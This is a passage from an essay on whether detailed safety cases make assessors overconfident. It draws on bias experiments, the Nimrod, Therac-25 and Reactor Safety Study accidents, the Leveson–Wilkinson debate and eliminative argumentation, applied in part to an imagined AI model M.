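An assessor who has already decided that M is safe might misread a bad test result as a good one, or she might recognise it as bad but give it little weight. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tried to find out which is more common. Twenty-four employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, investigated the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. They considered three possible causes: a crewman ramming the gunpowder in too hard, a spark of static electricity, and sabotage by the gun captain. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and after each round they divided 100 points among the causes according to how likely each seemed.

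They also rated how strongly each piece of evidence supported or contradicted each cause. They treated evidence against a cause as evidence for it, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. But people who were more confident in a cause tended to give more weight to later evidence for it, with a correlation of 0.31, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The participants were also good at ignoring irrelevant information. When the researchers considered a piece of evidence neutral about a cause, participants also rated it neutral 93% of the time. This counts against the idea that people easily mistake additional facts for proof. When participants did give a neutral item weight, they counted it in favour of a cause more often than against it (144 ratings to 103). This small tendency might add up in a safety case with hundreds of irrelevant facts.

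Half the participants filled in a table as they read, with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each possible cause. This is part of a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which is supposed to reduce confirmation bias by making people compare explanations. The table below shows the correlation between confidence and the weight given to later evidence.

| Participants | Rated evidence in a table while reading | Read first, rated evidence at the end |
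|---|---|---|
| Intelligence experience | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| No intelligence experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

The technique seems to have helped the inexperienced participants a great deal and the experienced ones not at all. Experienced participants were less biased overall, so they had less to gain. The groups were tiny, and the researchers analysed several ratings from the same person as if they came from different people, so the results are less certain than they appear. The correlations between confidence and later ratings could also arise without either influencing the other, because someone who finds mechanical evidence convincing will rate it highly in every round.

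Since nobody knows for certain what caused the explosion, Cheikes and colleagues couldn't test whether anyone's confidence was justified. They describe an earlier experiment by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) that comes closer to the question of detail. Pairs of US Army intelligence analysts estimated which of three routes an enemy would use to attack, then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. The analysts' confidence tended to rise as the reports came in, whichever route they had first chosen, although evidence this evenly balanced should not, on the whole, have made them surer. They usually recognised when a report counted against their choice, but gave such reports less weight and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

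A safety case also mixes favourable, unfavourable and neutral material. If assessors behave like the army analysts, an author could include every unfavourable result and still make a sympathetic assessor more confident.

### Training analysts to look for contrary evidence

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested people whose work is quite close to an assessor's. They recruited 71 contributors to one European country's official assessment of risks such as floods, pandemics and war, and 118 students on master's courses in risk. Of these, 56 analysts and 116 students completed the experiment. The experiment's questions, some about national risks and others about everyday matters, measured whether participants test an idea by looking for evidence that could prove it wrong.

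On every test, analysts chose the biased approach for more than 35% of questions on average, and students for more than 45%. The analysts did better even on everyday questions, although the researchers had expected expertise to help only within its own field. The difference between the groups accounted for about 13% of the variation in how often people chose the biased approach, after setting aside the other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared = 0.133).

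Between two rounds of questions, everyone received about 40 minutes of training, with a lecture on biases and a group exercise based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Scores then fell by similar amounts in both groups, with an effect size of 0.109. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The second round used different questions, which rules out remembered answers but not growing familiarity with that type of puzzle. It also came straight after the training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last until an analyst's next assignment.

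People still showed plenty of bias after the training. Both groups thought they were less biased than average, before and after the training, and these beliefs had almost no relationship to their scores. An assessor's assurance that she read a safety case with an open mind is therefore weak evidence that she did. This is another reason to be cautious about interviews in which practitioners judge their own methods.

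A puzzle about which evidence to look for resembles only part of an assessor's job. When an assessor receives a finished safety case, someone else has already chosen the evidence. The training might prompt her to ask for what is missing, and the experiment gives some reason to hope it would, but its participants did not read a safety argument.

### The missing experiment

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, find very little research on whether safety cases make systems safer than other uses of the same money would. The main review of safety cases' effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on what interviewees said about their own work. Habli and colleagues call published accounts of large projects little more than detailed anecdotes. All five studies of practitioners that Diemert and colleagues list, published between 2008 and 2022, likewise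 relied on interviews or questionnaires.

Habli and two colleagues, who all work on safety cases, stress that poor evidence doesn't mean safety cases are ineffective, and that most other safety methods have the same problem. Good evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop a dangerous system twice, once with a safety case and once without. The researchers also observe that, at worst, writing a safety case gives engineers the impression that safety cases are valuable. They want studies that compare rival explanations of how safety cases affect people's behaviour, including explanations unfavourable to safety cases.

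No published experiment appears to have varied only the detail of a safety case and checked assessors' confidence against a known correct answer. Such an experiment is possible because researchers would need to vary only the documents, not the systems they describe. They could write sound safety cases for four systems, then make a flawed copy of each. One flawed copy, for example, might show that the tests used an older, weaker version of the system. The researchers would then write every case at two lengths, such as 20 and 80 pages. The longer version would divide the reasoning more finely and add explanation, but both would contain the same facts about the system, including any that reveal a flaw.

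Each professional assessor would read four safety cases, each about a different system: one short and sound, one long and sound, one short and flawed, and one long and flawed. Researchers would rotate the systems so that each appeared equally often in every form. After each case, the assessor would give the probability that the evidence supports the top claim, decide whether to approve the system, and list any flaws. The probability question has to be about the argument rather than the system's safety, because a safe system can have a flawed safety argument, as the Brookhaven collider apparently did.

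Rival explanations predict different results. The figures below are invented averages of assessors' confidence.

| What extra detail does | Sound, short | Sound, long | Flawed, short | Flawed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades people of anything | 70% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Helps people find flaws | 70% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Hides flaws | 70% | 70% | 50% | 65% |

*Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019) provides a way to score the lists of flaws. In its experiments, participants looked for security flaws in a software design, and the researchers checked their answers against a list of 48 known flaws. *Recall* is the share of known flaws that a person finds, and *precision* is the share of their reported flaws that are real. An assessor of a safety case might also find a real flaw that the researchers hadn't planted, so independent experts would have to check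 unexpected answers before marking them wrong.

The main obstacle is finding enough assessors. Suppose their confidence in the same case typically varies by 20 percentage points (the standard deviation), and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of length on flawed cases, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of ratings they need for each version is about

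2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 10² ≈ 63

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that threshold and that chance of detection. As each assessor reads one case of each kind, they would need 63 assessors, more than three times as many people as Diemert and colleagues interviewed. Detecting a 10-point change in the gap between sound and flawed cases would take about 125. Fewer would be enough if some people are consistently more confident than others, because the researchers could compare each person's ratings with one another. If a short case takes half a day to read and a long one takes a day and a half, 63 assessors would need 252 working days in total. A government institute or a large AI developer could afford that.

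The researchers would choose to make half the cases flawed, so an assessor used to better safety cases might seem overconfident simply because she expected fewer flaws. The difference between her ratings of long and short cases would be more informative than their overall level. Assessors who know they are in an experiment may also read more suspiciously than they do at work, which could hide an effect of length that exists in practice. The researchers should vary the deadline too, because someone who has one day to read 80 pages may miss a flaw she would find if she had a week.

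## Accidents that followed detailed safety analyses

Until someone runs that experiment, accidents that happened after real assessors accepted a safety argument provide a rougher test. In three well-documented cases, engineers had analysed at length the hazards of a military aircraft, a radiotherapy machine and a nuclear reactor. Investigators found plenty of unwarranted confidence, but much less evidence that the detail of the analyses had caused it.

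### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan when its crew received warnings of fire and smoke. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, described the next few minutes in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but the plane exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board.

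Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The danger had built up over twenty years. The original manufacturer fitted the first duct in about 1969, its successor added another in about 1979, and in about 1989 the successor permanently installed in-flight refuelling equipment.

In September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, carried out the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

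Haddon-Cave calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot-air ducts, was in both groups, so the percentages overlap. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved them without reading any of them.

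The project team then assessed the remaining hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". Its leader later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher, Army Technology reported. The team had also had a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Nobody considered what this meant for the fleet or its safety case, according to *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a Human Factors 101 article by a former specialist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

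In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologised. Three weeks later the Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, reported that the company's chairman had dismissed Haddon-Cave's conclusions.

### Whether detail caused the confidence

Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The assumption predated the safety case, so the safety case can't have created it. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment was much newer than the plane, and the air force flew its Nimrods more heavily from the late 1990s, so the early decades hadn't tested the aircraft as crews were using it in 2006.

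The contents of the safety case can't have persuaded people who didn't read them. An assessor who read as far as H73 would have found a possible catastrophic fire that nobody had properly assessed, which should have sharply reduced her confidence. In this respect the Nimrod case supports the advocates of detail, because the documents contained a warning that could have saved the crew.

The mere existence of a large body of work may still have reassured people. Haddon-Cave writes that the project team and QinetiQ "were lulled into a false sense of security", and he recalls in a later speech that they signed off the safety case during a slide presentation on a warm afternoon. The safety case's length may also have contributed by discouraging people from reading it. If it had opened with a one-page list of unresolved hazards, they would have been harder to overlook before approval. But the same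 people failed to ask basic questions at the meetings, so they might have approved a short document just as carelessly.

They had other reasons to hurry. Haddon-Cave devotes much of his report to cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, including a target of reducing costs by 20% in five years. His chapter on this period describes how safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda". An overworked team with a plane it already believed to be safe would probably have been overconfident whatever the safety case looked like. Most plausibly, the safety case kept the team from questioning that belief. It may also have strengthened the belief, but the inquiry did not measure anyone's confidence before and after the safety case.

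Haddon-Cave believes that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This is hard to prove, but it makes him hard to cite in support of the argument that safety cases are harmful in themselves.

### From safety cases to "Risk Cases"

The Review lists twelve faults in British military safety cases generally, which Haddon-Cave repeats in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Among other faults, he found that safety cases were too long and repetitive, were full of obscure language, and tended to give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He thinks consultants often added bulk to justify their invoices and to give the report a "thud factor". Safety cases could also cost far more than the risk warranted.

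His other complaints are about who did the work and how, and shortening the documents would not fix them. Ministry teams routinely hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Authors collected decades-old design documents and ignored the effects of age. They left out the people who flew and maintained the planes, and hardly anyone at the Nimrods' base knew the safety case existed. They wrote to comply with regulations, assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and put the finished document on a shelf. Auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure but seldom whether the argument was any good.

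Many of them were familiar. Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, had already warned that safety cases tended to become bureaucratic. He thought a safety case need only state which methods its authors had used and where to find the details. Haddon-Cave also cites an article by Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, on the "illusion of pictures", in which complicated coloured diagrams make both authors and readers overconfident. Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams several yards long, and tells engineers that there is "a false comfort in complexity". Both men are describing what they have seen over long careers, and neither offers a measurement.

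He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The armed forces and their regulator, rather than outside companies, would write them, with a major role for maintainers and operators. Each type of aircraft would have one concise document backed by one risk register. He wanted the documents to be "SHAPED": succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He still called safety cases "invaluable" if used properly.

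That December, Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The new name for safety cases did not last. *MASSC Issue 3*, a later British manual for military aircraft, uses "safety case" throughout its chapter headings, and in November 2025 a lecture at HAW Hamburg, a German university, described work on an "Air System Safety Case" for the air force's new Chinook helicopters. It is unknown whether the reforms made assessors' confidence more accurate.

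### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some died and others were seriously injured.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had analysed the machine's safety in 1983 with a fault tree. The analysts assumed that testing had removed most programming errors and excluded any that remained, so they considered only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random electrical disturbances. Leveson and Turner report that the analysts assigned a probability of four in a billion to "computer selects wrong mode" and one in 100 billion to "computer selects wrong energy", with no justification for either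 figure.

A reader could easily have concluded from those labels that the analysts had covered software, since a programming error is one of the most obvious reasons for a computer to select the wrong mode. In the experiment with the car that wouldn't start, people overlooked causes when the whole branch was missing. The Therac-25's fault tree had the right branch but left out the most important causes within it, which is probably even harder to notice. The very small probabilities may also have helped hide the omission, because an assessor who sees a figure of one in 100 billion has little reason to spend time on that part of the tree.

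The analysts had a reason to trust the software. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, much of it came from two older machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, which had run for years without detected errors. But Leveson and Turner found that the Therac-20 contained the same programming error that caused two of the overdoses. The Therac-20 had separate hardware that kept the error from hurting anyone, which the Therac-25 lacked, so the good record had depended on the hardware as well as the software. AECL made much the same mistake as the people who trusted the Nimrod because of its 30 years in service. In both cases, the system had changed in a way that made its past record a poor guide.

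Calculations also reassured AECL after the accidents began. When the machine injured a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch, redesigned the parts around it, and announced that the new design was at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. After the first of these, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked whether the machine could have caused a patient's injuries, and AECL replied that it could not.

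This case is stronger evidence than the Nimrod that an analysis can make people overconfident, because AECL cited its calculation and then acted as though the problem was solved. However, the company had commercial and legal reasons to deny that its product was dangerous, and might have done so without a calculation. The precise figure also wasn't based on detailed reasoning, since the engineers had not established that the switch was at fault.

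A later analysis of the machine did include software, as a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, explains. AECL gave software events a general failure rate of one in 10,000 per hour. Suppose, for illustration, that the 1983 figure of four in a billion was also an hourly rate, and that either hardware or software could make the machine select the wrong mode. The combined rate would be

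0.000000004 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001

so hardware would account for only about 0.004% of it. Any amount of extra work on the hardware would have left the answer unchanged. AECL's final report acknowledged that the results depended on the rate the company chose for software. The sidebar adds that AECL based this rate on the Therac-25's past performance, which is a doubtful guide for software whose errors appear only under particular conditions.

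Nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that only partial information is available about how AECL developed and managed the software. It is therefore unclear how many people outside the company saw the 1983 fault tree, or whether it affected any hospital's decision to use the machine.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400. The NRC describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, a method for estimating how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. The researchers used fault trees to estimate how often safety systems would fail, and calculated that a reactor's core had about a one in 20,000 chance of melting each year.

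Supporters of nuclear power emphasized these results. The government used the study as definitive proof that reactors were safe, according to the campaign group Fairewinds in its introduction to *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), the Union of Concerned Scientists' critical review of the study. In response to such criticism, the NRC commissioned its own review, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis.

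Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's method but not the confidence expressed in its results. According to an NRC summary, the group could not determine whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the study had in general greatly understated the range of possible error. Lewis repeated the point on *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, saying that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk of an accident, but was sure that it had understated the uncertainty.

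An understated uncertainty range matters even if the central estimate is right. Suppose a regulator hears that the risk of a core melt is one in 20,000 per year, and that the true figure could be up to five times higher. She can rule out anything worse than one in 4,000. If the true figure could be up to 50 times higher, she can rule out only risks above one in 400, and might reasonably demand more safeguards.

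The nuclear industry partly disagreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the consultancy Science Applications, argues that the study was most likely too pessimistic, with an average risk 12 times too high, but that its error ranges were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, reports that the industry's research institute had concluded that the study perhaps understated the error, but not necessarily "greatly". If the consultants were right, the study made its readers too confident in the numbers, but because it overestimated the danger, it may also have made them less confident in safety than they should have been.

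Lewis's group also found that the study's lack of clarity made its reasoning hard to follow, and that this "crippled many efforts to accomplish responsible peer reviews". This is the most direct evidence in the three cases that a long technical argument can obstruct its critics. But the complaint was about clarity, and a well-organised study of the same length might have been easy to criticise. When critics found good objections, the study's staff sometimes ignored or evaded them.

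The Reactor Safety Study's executive summary also misled people. According to an NRC press release, the group concluded that the summary described the study poorly and had "lent itself to misuse" in public debate. Haddon-Cave wanted short documents because people would read them, but readers of this one learned the reassuring numbers without the doubts behind them. A short safety case therefore needs to include the main uncertainties, even if it leaves out most of the calculations.

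In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE International. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

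Many people took the accident as proof that the study had been wrong, but a single accident can't prove that. American reactors had by then operated for roughly 400 reactor-years in total. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about

400 / 20,000 = 2%

If the true risk was ten times higher, the chance was about 18%. The accident was nine times as probable on the higher estimate, which is a good reason to move towards that estimate but leaves considerable doubt. Very little radiation escaped, so the accident did not contradict the study's prediction that most core melts would kill few people. The study had also identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important causes of accidents, and Three Mile Island involved both. Regulators might have been better prepared if they had paid more attention to that part of the analysis and less to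 the overall figure.

### Selection, hindsight and comparison

Where the law requires a detailed safety case for every system, every accident will follow one, whether or not detail does any harm. Suppose 900 systems have long safety cases, 100 have short ones, and 1% of each group has a serious accident. Nine of the ten accidents would involve systems with long safety cases, even though length made no difference. Because inquiries follow accidents, investigators would not examine the 891 systems with long safety cases and no accident, where a page of detail might have led an engineer to replace a dangerous part.

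The lesson drawn from an accident also depends on the rules in force at the time. After an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry led Britain to require safety cases offshore. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* and found that high-profile accidents had often encouraged the adoption of safety cases. After Nimrod, however, Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases. Someone who read only the Piper Alpha report would conclude that companies need to write more, the opposite of what they would conclude from the Nimrod report alone.

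Hindsight also distorts the evidence. After the fire, a note about fuel and hot pipes looks like an obvious warning, but in 2004 it was one entry in a long list, and the other open hazards did not destroy a Nimrod. Hollnagel and Macleod argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that finding the cause of an accident is a psychological and social process that can never be completely free of bias. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who study safety management, warn of hindsight bias and attribution error, the tendency to blame people's character for what their circumstances made them do. Haddon-Cave named and criticised ten individuals, although he also described the pressures on them at length.

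Hindsight is less likely to have biased some of these findings than others. QinetiQ approved reports it had not read, which would have been bad practice even if no Nimrod had caught fire. AECL's analysts wrote in 1983 that they were excluding programming errors. Lewis's group published its criticism six months before Three Mile Island, so the accident could not have influenced its judgement. Findings about motives and states of mind, such as whether a thick report reassured someone, are the least secure, because investigators had to reconstruct these years later from interviews with people who had reason to defend themselves.

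### Leveson and her critics

Industries that don't use safety cases can serve as a comparison group for those that do. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-authored the Therac-25 investigation, attempted this comparison in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wrote it after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, when many people were urging the United States to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. She writes that some industries with safety cases have had "much higher accident rates", and gives offshore oil as an example.

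Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who had helped develop the British offshore rules, replied in a review with the same title as Leveson's paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He points out that she gives no source for the claim, and he says that North Sea data do not support it. He is right about the missing source, but the figures he refers to begin only in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory offshore, so they can't show whether accidents became more or less common when the rules changed. Wilkinson acknowledges that major accidents are too rare, and have too many other influences, for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases.

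Leveson later expressed similar doubts. On a safety engineers' email list in 2014, she called it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to their ways of regulating safety. When another engineer credited safety cases for Britain's good record on workplace safety, she answered that the record predated them by at least a century. Yet three days later she noted that civil aviation, which doesn't use safety cases, has some of the best accident statistics. She had also praised the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which doesn't use them either. Wilkinson thinks submarines are a poor comparison for oil rigs, since the navy runs a small number of similar vessels and hardly any two rigs are alike. Accident rates therefore don't show which side is right.

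Leveson's more important argument is that setting out to prove a system safe invites confirmation bias, because some evidence of safety can always be found. In slides hosted by the research network CPS-VO, she gives Nimrod as an example, but she overstates the inquiry's findings when she claims that it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave blamed design flaws, poor work on one particular safety case and years of disruption at the ministry, and he wanted to keep safety cases. He does support her narrower point about bias, since one of the twelve faults he lists is that people writing safety cases argue that an aircraft is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

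Critics of Leveson mostly accept that the bias exists. Wilkinson agrees that it is an important problem. Habli and colleagues, the safety-case researchers who called for better studies, consider it a credible objection, but they reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers always write safety cases at the end of a project. Engineers did write the Nimrod safety case more than 30 years after the project ended, so they had little opportunity to change the design and a strong temptation to defend it.

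Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, objects to how the term "confirmation bias" is used. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), he reserves it for cases where someone believes a claim, acts on it, sees nothing go wrong and becomes more certain as a result. His example is a vicar who cycles fast through a dangerous junction every Sunday and hasn't yet met a car. On this definition, writing a one-sided safety case is not confirmation bias. The belief that a Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years fits the definition much better.

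Psychologists use the term more broadly than Ladkin does, and changing the name would not make one-sided evidence any more reliable. But Ladkin also describes a different mistake, accepting a safety case because it is long and honest people worked hard on it. He calls this "a bias worthy of a name". This is the clearest statement of the worry about detail in the dispute, although he gives no example of an assessor who made the mistake.

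Leveson would prefer regulators to set specific procedures based on past experience. She argues that following a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't choose what evidence to present. Tracy White, another engineer in the email discussion, replied that a company can report that it did everything on the list, but nobody has to explain why the list is sufficient for that particular system. This problem would be worse for a new technology, because there is little past experience to draw on.

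Wilkinson recommends that a regulator rigorously challenge every safety case, as he says happens offshore in Britain and Australia. He also quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But the review was about perceived benefits, so it has the same weakness as other surveys of opinion.

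Leveson doubts that most regulators could provide such a challenge. She argues that reviewers have the same biases as authors, and that no one can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might submit. She describes a European regulator who accepted risk calculations because the systems were too complex for his staff to understand, and who couldn't explain how they would judge whether the calculations were reasonable. Regulators can also be short of staff. By her figures, Norway had about 100 staff to audit 105 offshore installations and Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs, but the United States had around 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. With so few inspectors, each additional page in a safety case leaves less time for checking the others.

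## Re-examinations of engineering safety cases already accepted

Researchers and one software company have re-examined completed safety cases without an accident prompting them. They found many flaws, including some in safety cases that auditors had approved, but the flaws had no clear connection with the length or detail of the arguments.

### Fallacies in three safety arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, tested their hunch that safety arguments often contain fallacies. They collected eight public safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. These covered a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and Europe's whole air traffic system. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked the reasoning they thought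 was faulty, and then agreed on which of their notes described real fallacies.

| Safety case | What they read | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft spacing | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole air traffic system | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Both air traffic cases were preliminary, so their authors might have corrected some of these flaws before anyone relied on them.

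The most common flaw in the aircraft spacing case was support that was irrelevant to the claim. For example, the case claimed there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, and gave four supporting claims. Only one was about validity. The other three stated only that the training programme had various specifications. An assessor who counted the supporting claims would have thought the argument had four times as much support as it did.

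One flaw in the air traffic system case came from how its authors divided the problem. They argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, but they ignored the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. Dividing the airspace into smaller regions would have made the argument more detailed but worsened this gap by adding more borders.

The longest of the three arguments had the fewest fallacies, which counts against the idea that long arguments are usually worse. Both readers also found it the most convincing. But it was also written in prose, where fallacies may be harder to spot than in a diagram. For the air traffic cases, the researchers read only the diagrams, and the accompanying text may have supplied some of the missing reasoning. Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

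Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. It includes the "verbose argument", in which irrelevant material could distract a reader from a weakly supported claim. They recorded no verbose arguments in the three cases, although reader A noted five "red herrings", irrelevant points that draw attention away from the issue.

The two readers often noticed different flaws. Some of this disagreement is trivial, because the aircraft spacing case repeated one faulty inference 15 times, and reader B marked every instance while reader A stopped after the first few. If we count that inference once, there were 31 separate flaws. Reader A found 24, reader B found 12, and only 5 were the same. Reader B therefore found about a fifth of the flaws that A found. If B also found about a fifth of all the flaws there were, the total would be

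24 × 12 / 5 ≈ 58

and the two readers together would have missed 27 of them. This is a very rough estimate, since it assumes that every flaw was equally easy to find and that the readers' chances of finding it were independent. Reader A also had more training in logic. Still, it suggests that an assessor shouldn't be greatly reassured when a single careful reviewer finds nothing wrong.

The researchers expected to find fallacies and had no arguments known to be sound for comparison, so we can't tell how often they would have objected to good reasoning. They also judged the arguments rather than the systems, which may have been safe. They planned controlled trials to test whether their list helps reviewers spot bad arguments.

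Few safety cases are public, which makes this work hard to repeat on a larger scale. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched twenty years of research for safety arguments with recorded defeaters. They ended up with six, even after including their own team's work.

### Building an argument out of doubts

Greenwell and colleagues looked for mistakes in finished arguments, whereas *eliminative argumentation* has authors look for them while writing. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) set out its main principle in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*: confidence in a claim should grow as people identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it. They trace this principle to Francis Bacon. Under it, a successful test adds no confidence until someone explains which doubt it removes.

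The author writes down a claim, the evidence for it and the rule that links them, then looks for reasons to doubt each one. The following doubts might apply to the claim that the imaginary model M cannot find security flaws.

- The claim is wrong: a customer has already used M to find a flaw. (This is a *rebutting* defeater.)
- The evidence is wrong: the testers used an older version of M. (This is an *undermining* defeater.)
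- The link between them is weak: M did badly on the exercises, but the exercises were nothing like real software. (This is an *undercutting* defeater.)

The first doubt, if correct, would prove the claim false, but the other two would only leave it unsupported.

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) works through the claim that a medical device's keypad markings are unambiguous. The person writing the safety case first considers what would prove the claim false, such as experts finding an ambiguous marking or users pressing the wrong key because of one. In the example, an expert review found no ambiguous markings and the device's logs showed no user errors. An ordinary safety case might stop there, but eliminative argumentation requires the writer to question this evidence too.

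| Evidence | Doubt | What it attacks | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | The experts reviewed an old design | The evidence | Yes |
| Expert review | The review process was poor | The link | Yes |
| Error logs | The logs were inaccurate | The evidence | Yes |
| Error logs | There were too few trials to reveal every ambiguity | The link | Yes |
| Error logs | The users were not typical | The link | No |
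| Error logs | The conditions were not typical | The link | No |

The safety case author keeps raising doubts about a claim until no further doubt seems credible, and records any that remain unresolved. If four of six doubts have been resolved, Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6, or "4 out of 6", and stress that this does not mean the claim has a two-thirds chance of being true. They are mainly interested in the two unresolved doubts, because an assessor can see from them what could still be wrong.

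Their emphasis on unresolved doubts makes sense because the interviews with practitioners suggested that authors can inflate the number of doubts they have resolved. AI could make this easier. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the developers of two industrial safety cases judged 171 AI-written doubts and confirmed only 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" doubts and recommends that authors justify each doubt they include or dismiss.

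Eliminative argumentation also has a more basic limit, which its inventors acknowledge in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023). Listing doubts replaces the question of whether the supporting claims are sufficient with the question of whether the safety case's author has thought of every doubt. An author who wants a system to pass may not try very hard to think of more.

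### The QNX operating system

BlackBerry QNX prepared six safety cases for its operating system, one in 2010 and one each year from 2012 to 2016. According to Hobbs, who worked there, the company wrote each case twice. One version used Goal Structuring Notation because outside auditors expected it. The other, meant to convince the company's own safety engineers, was a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram used to calculate the probability of a claim from probabilities for the evidence. All six cases satisfied the auditors, who from 2013 also certified the product to the strictest level of a safety standard for road vehicles.

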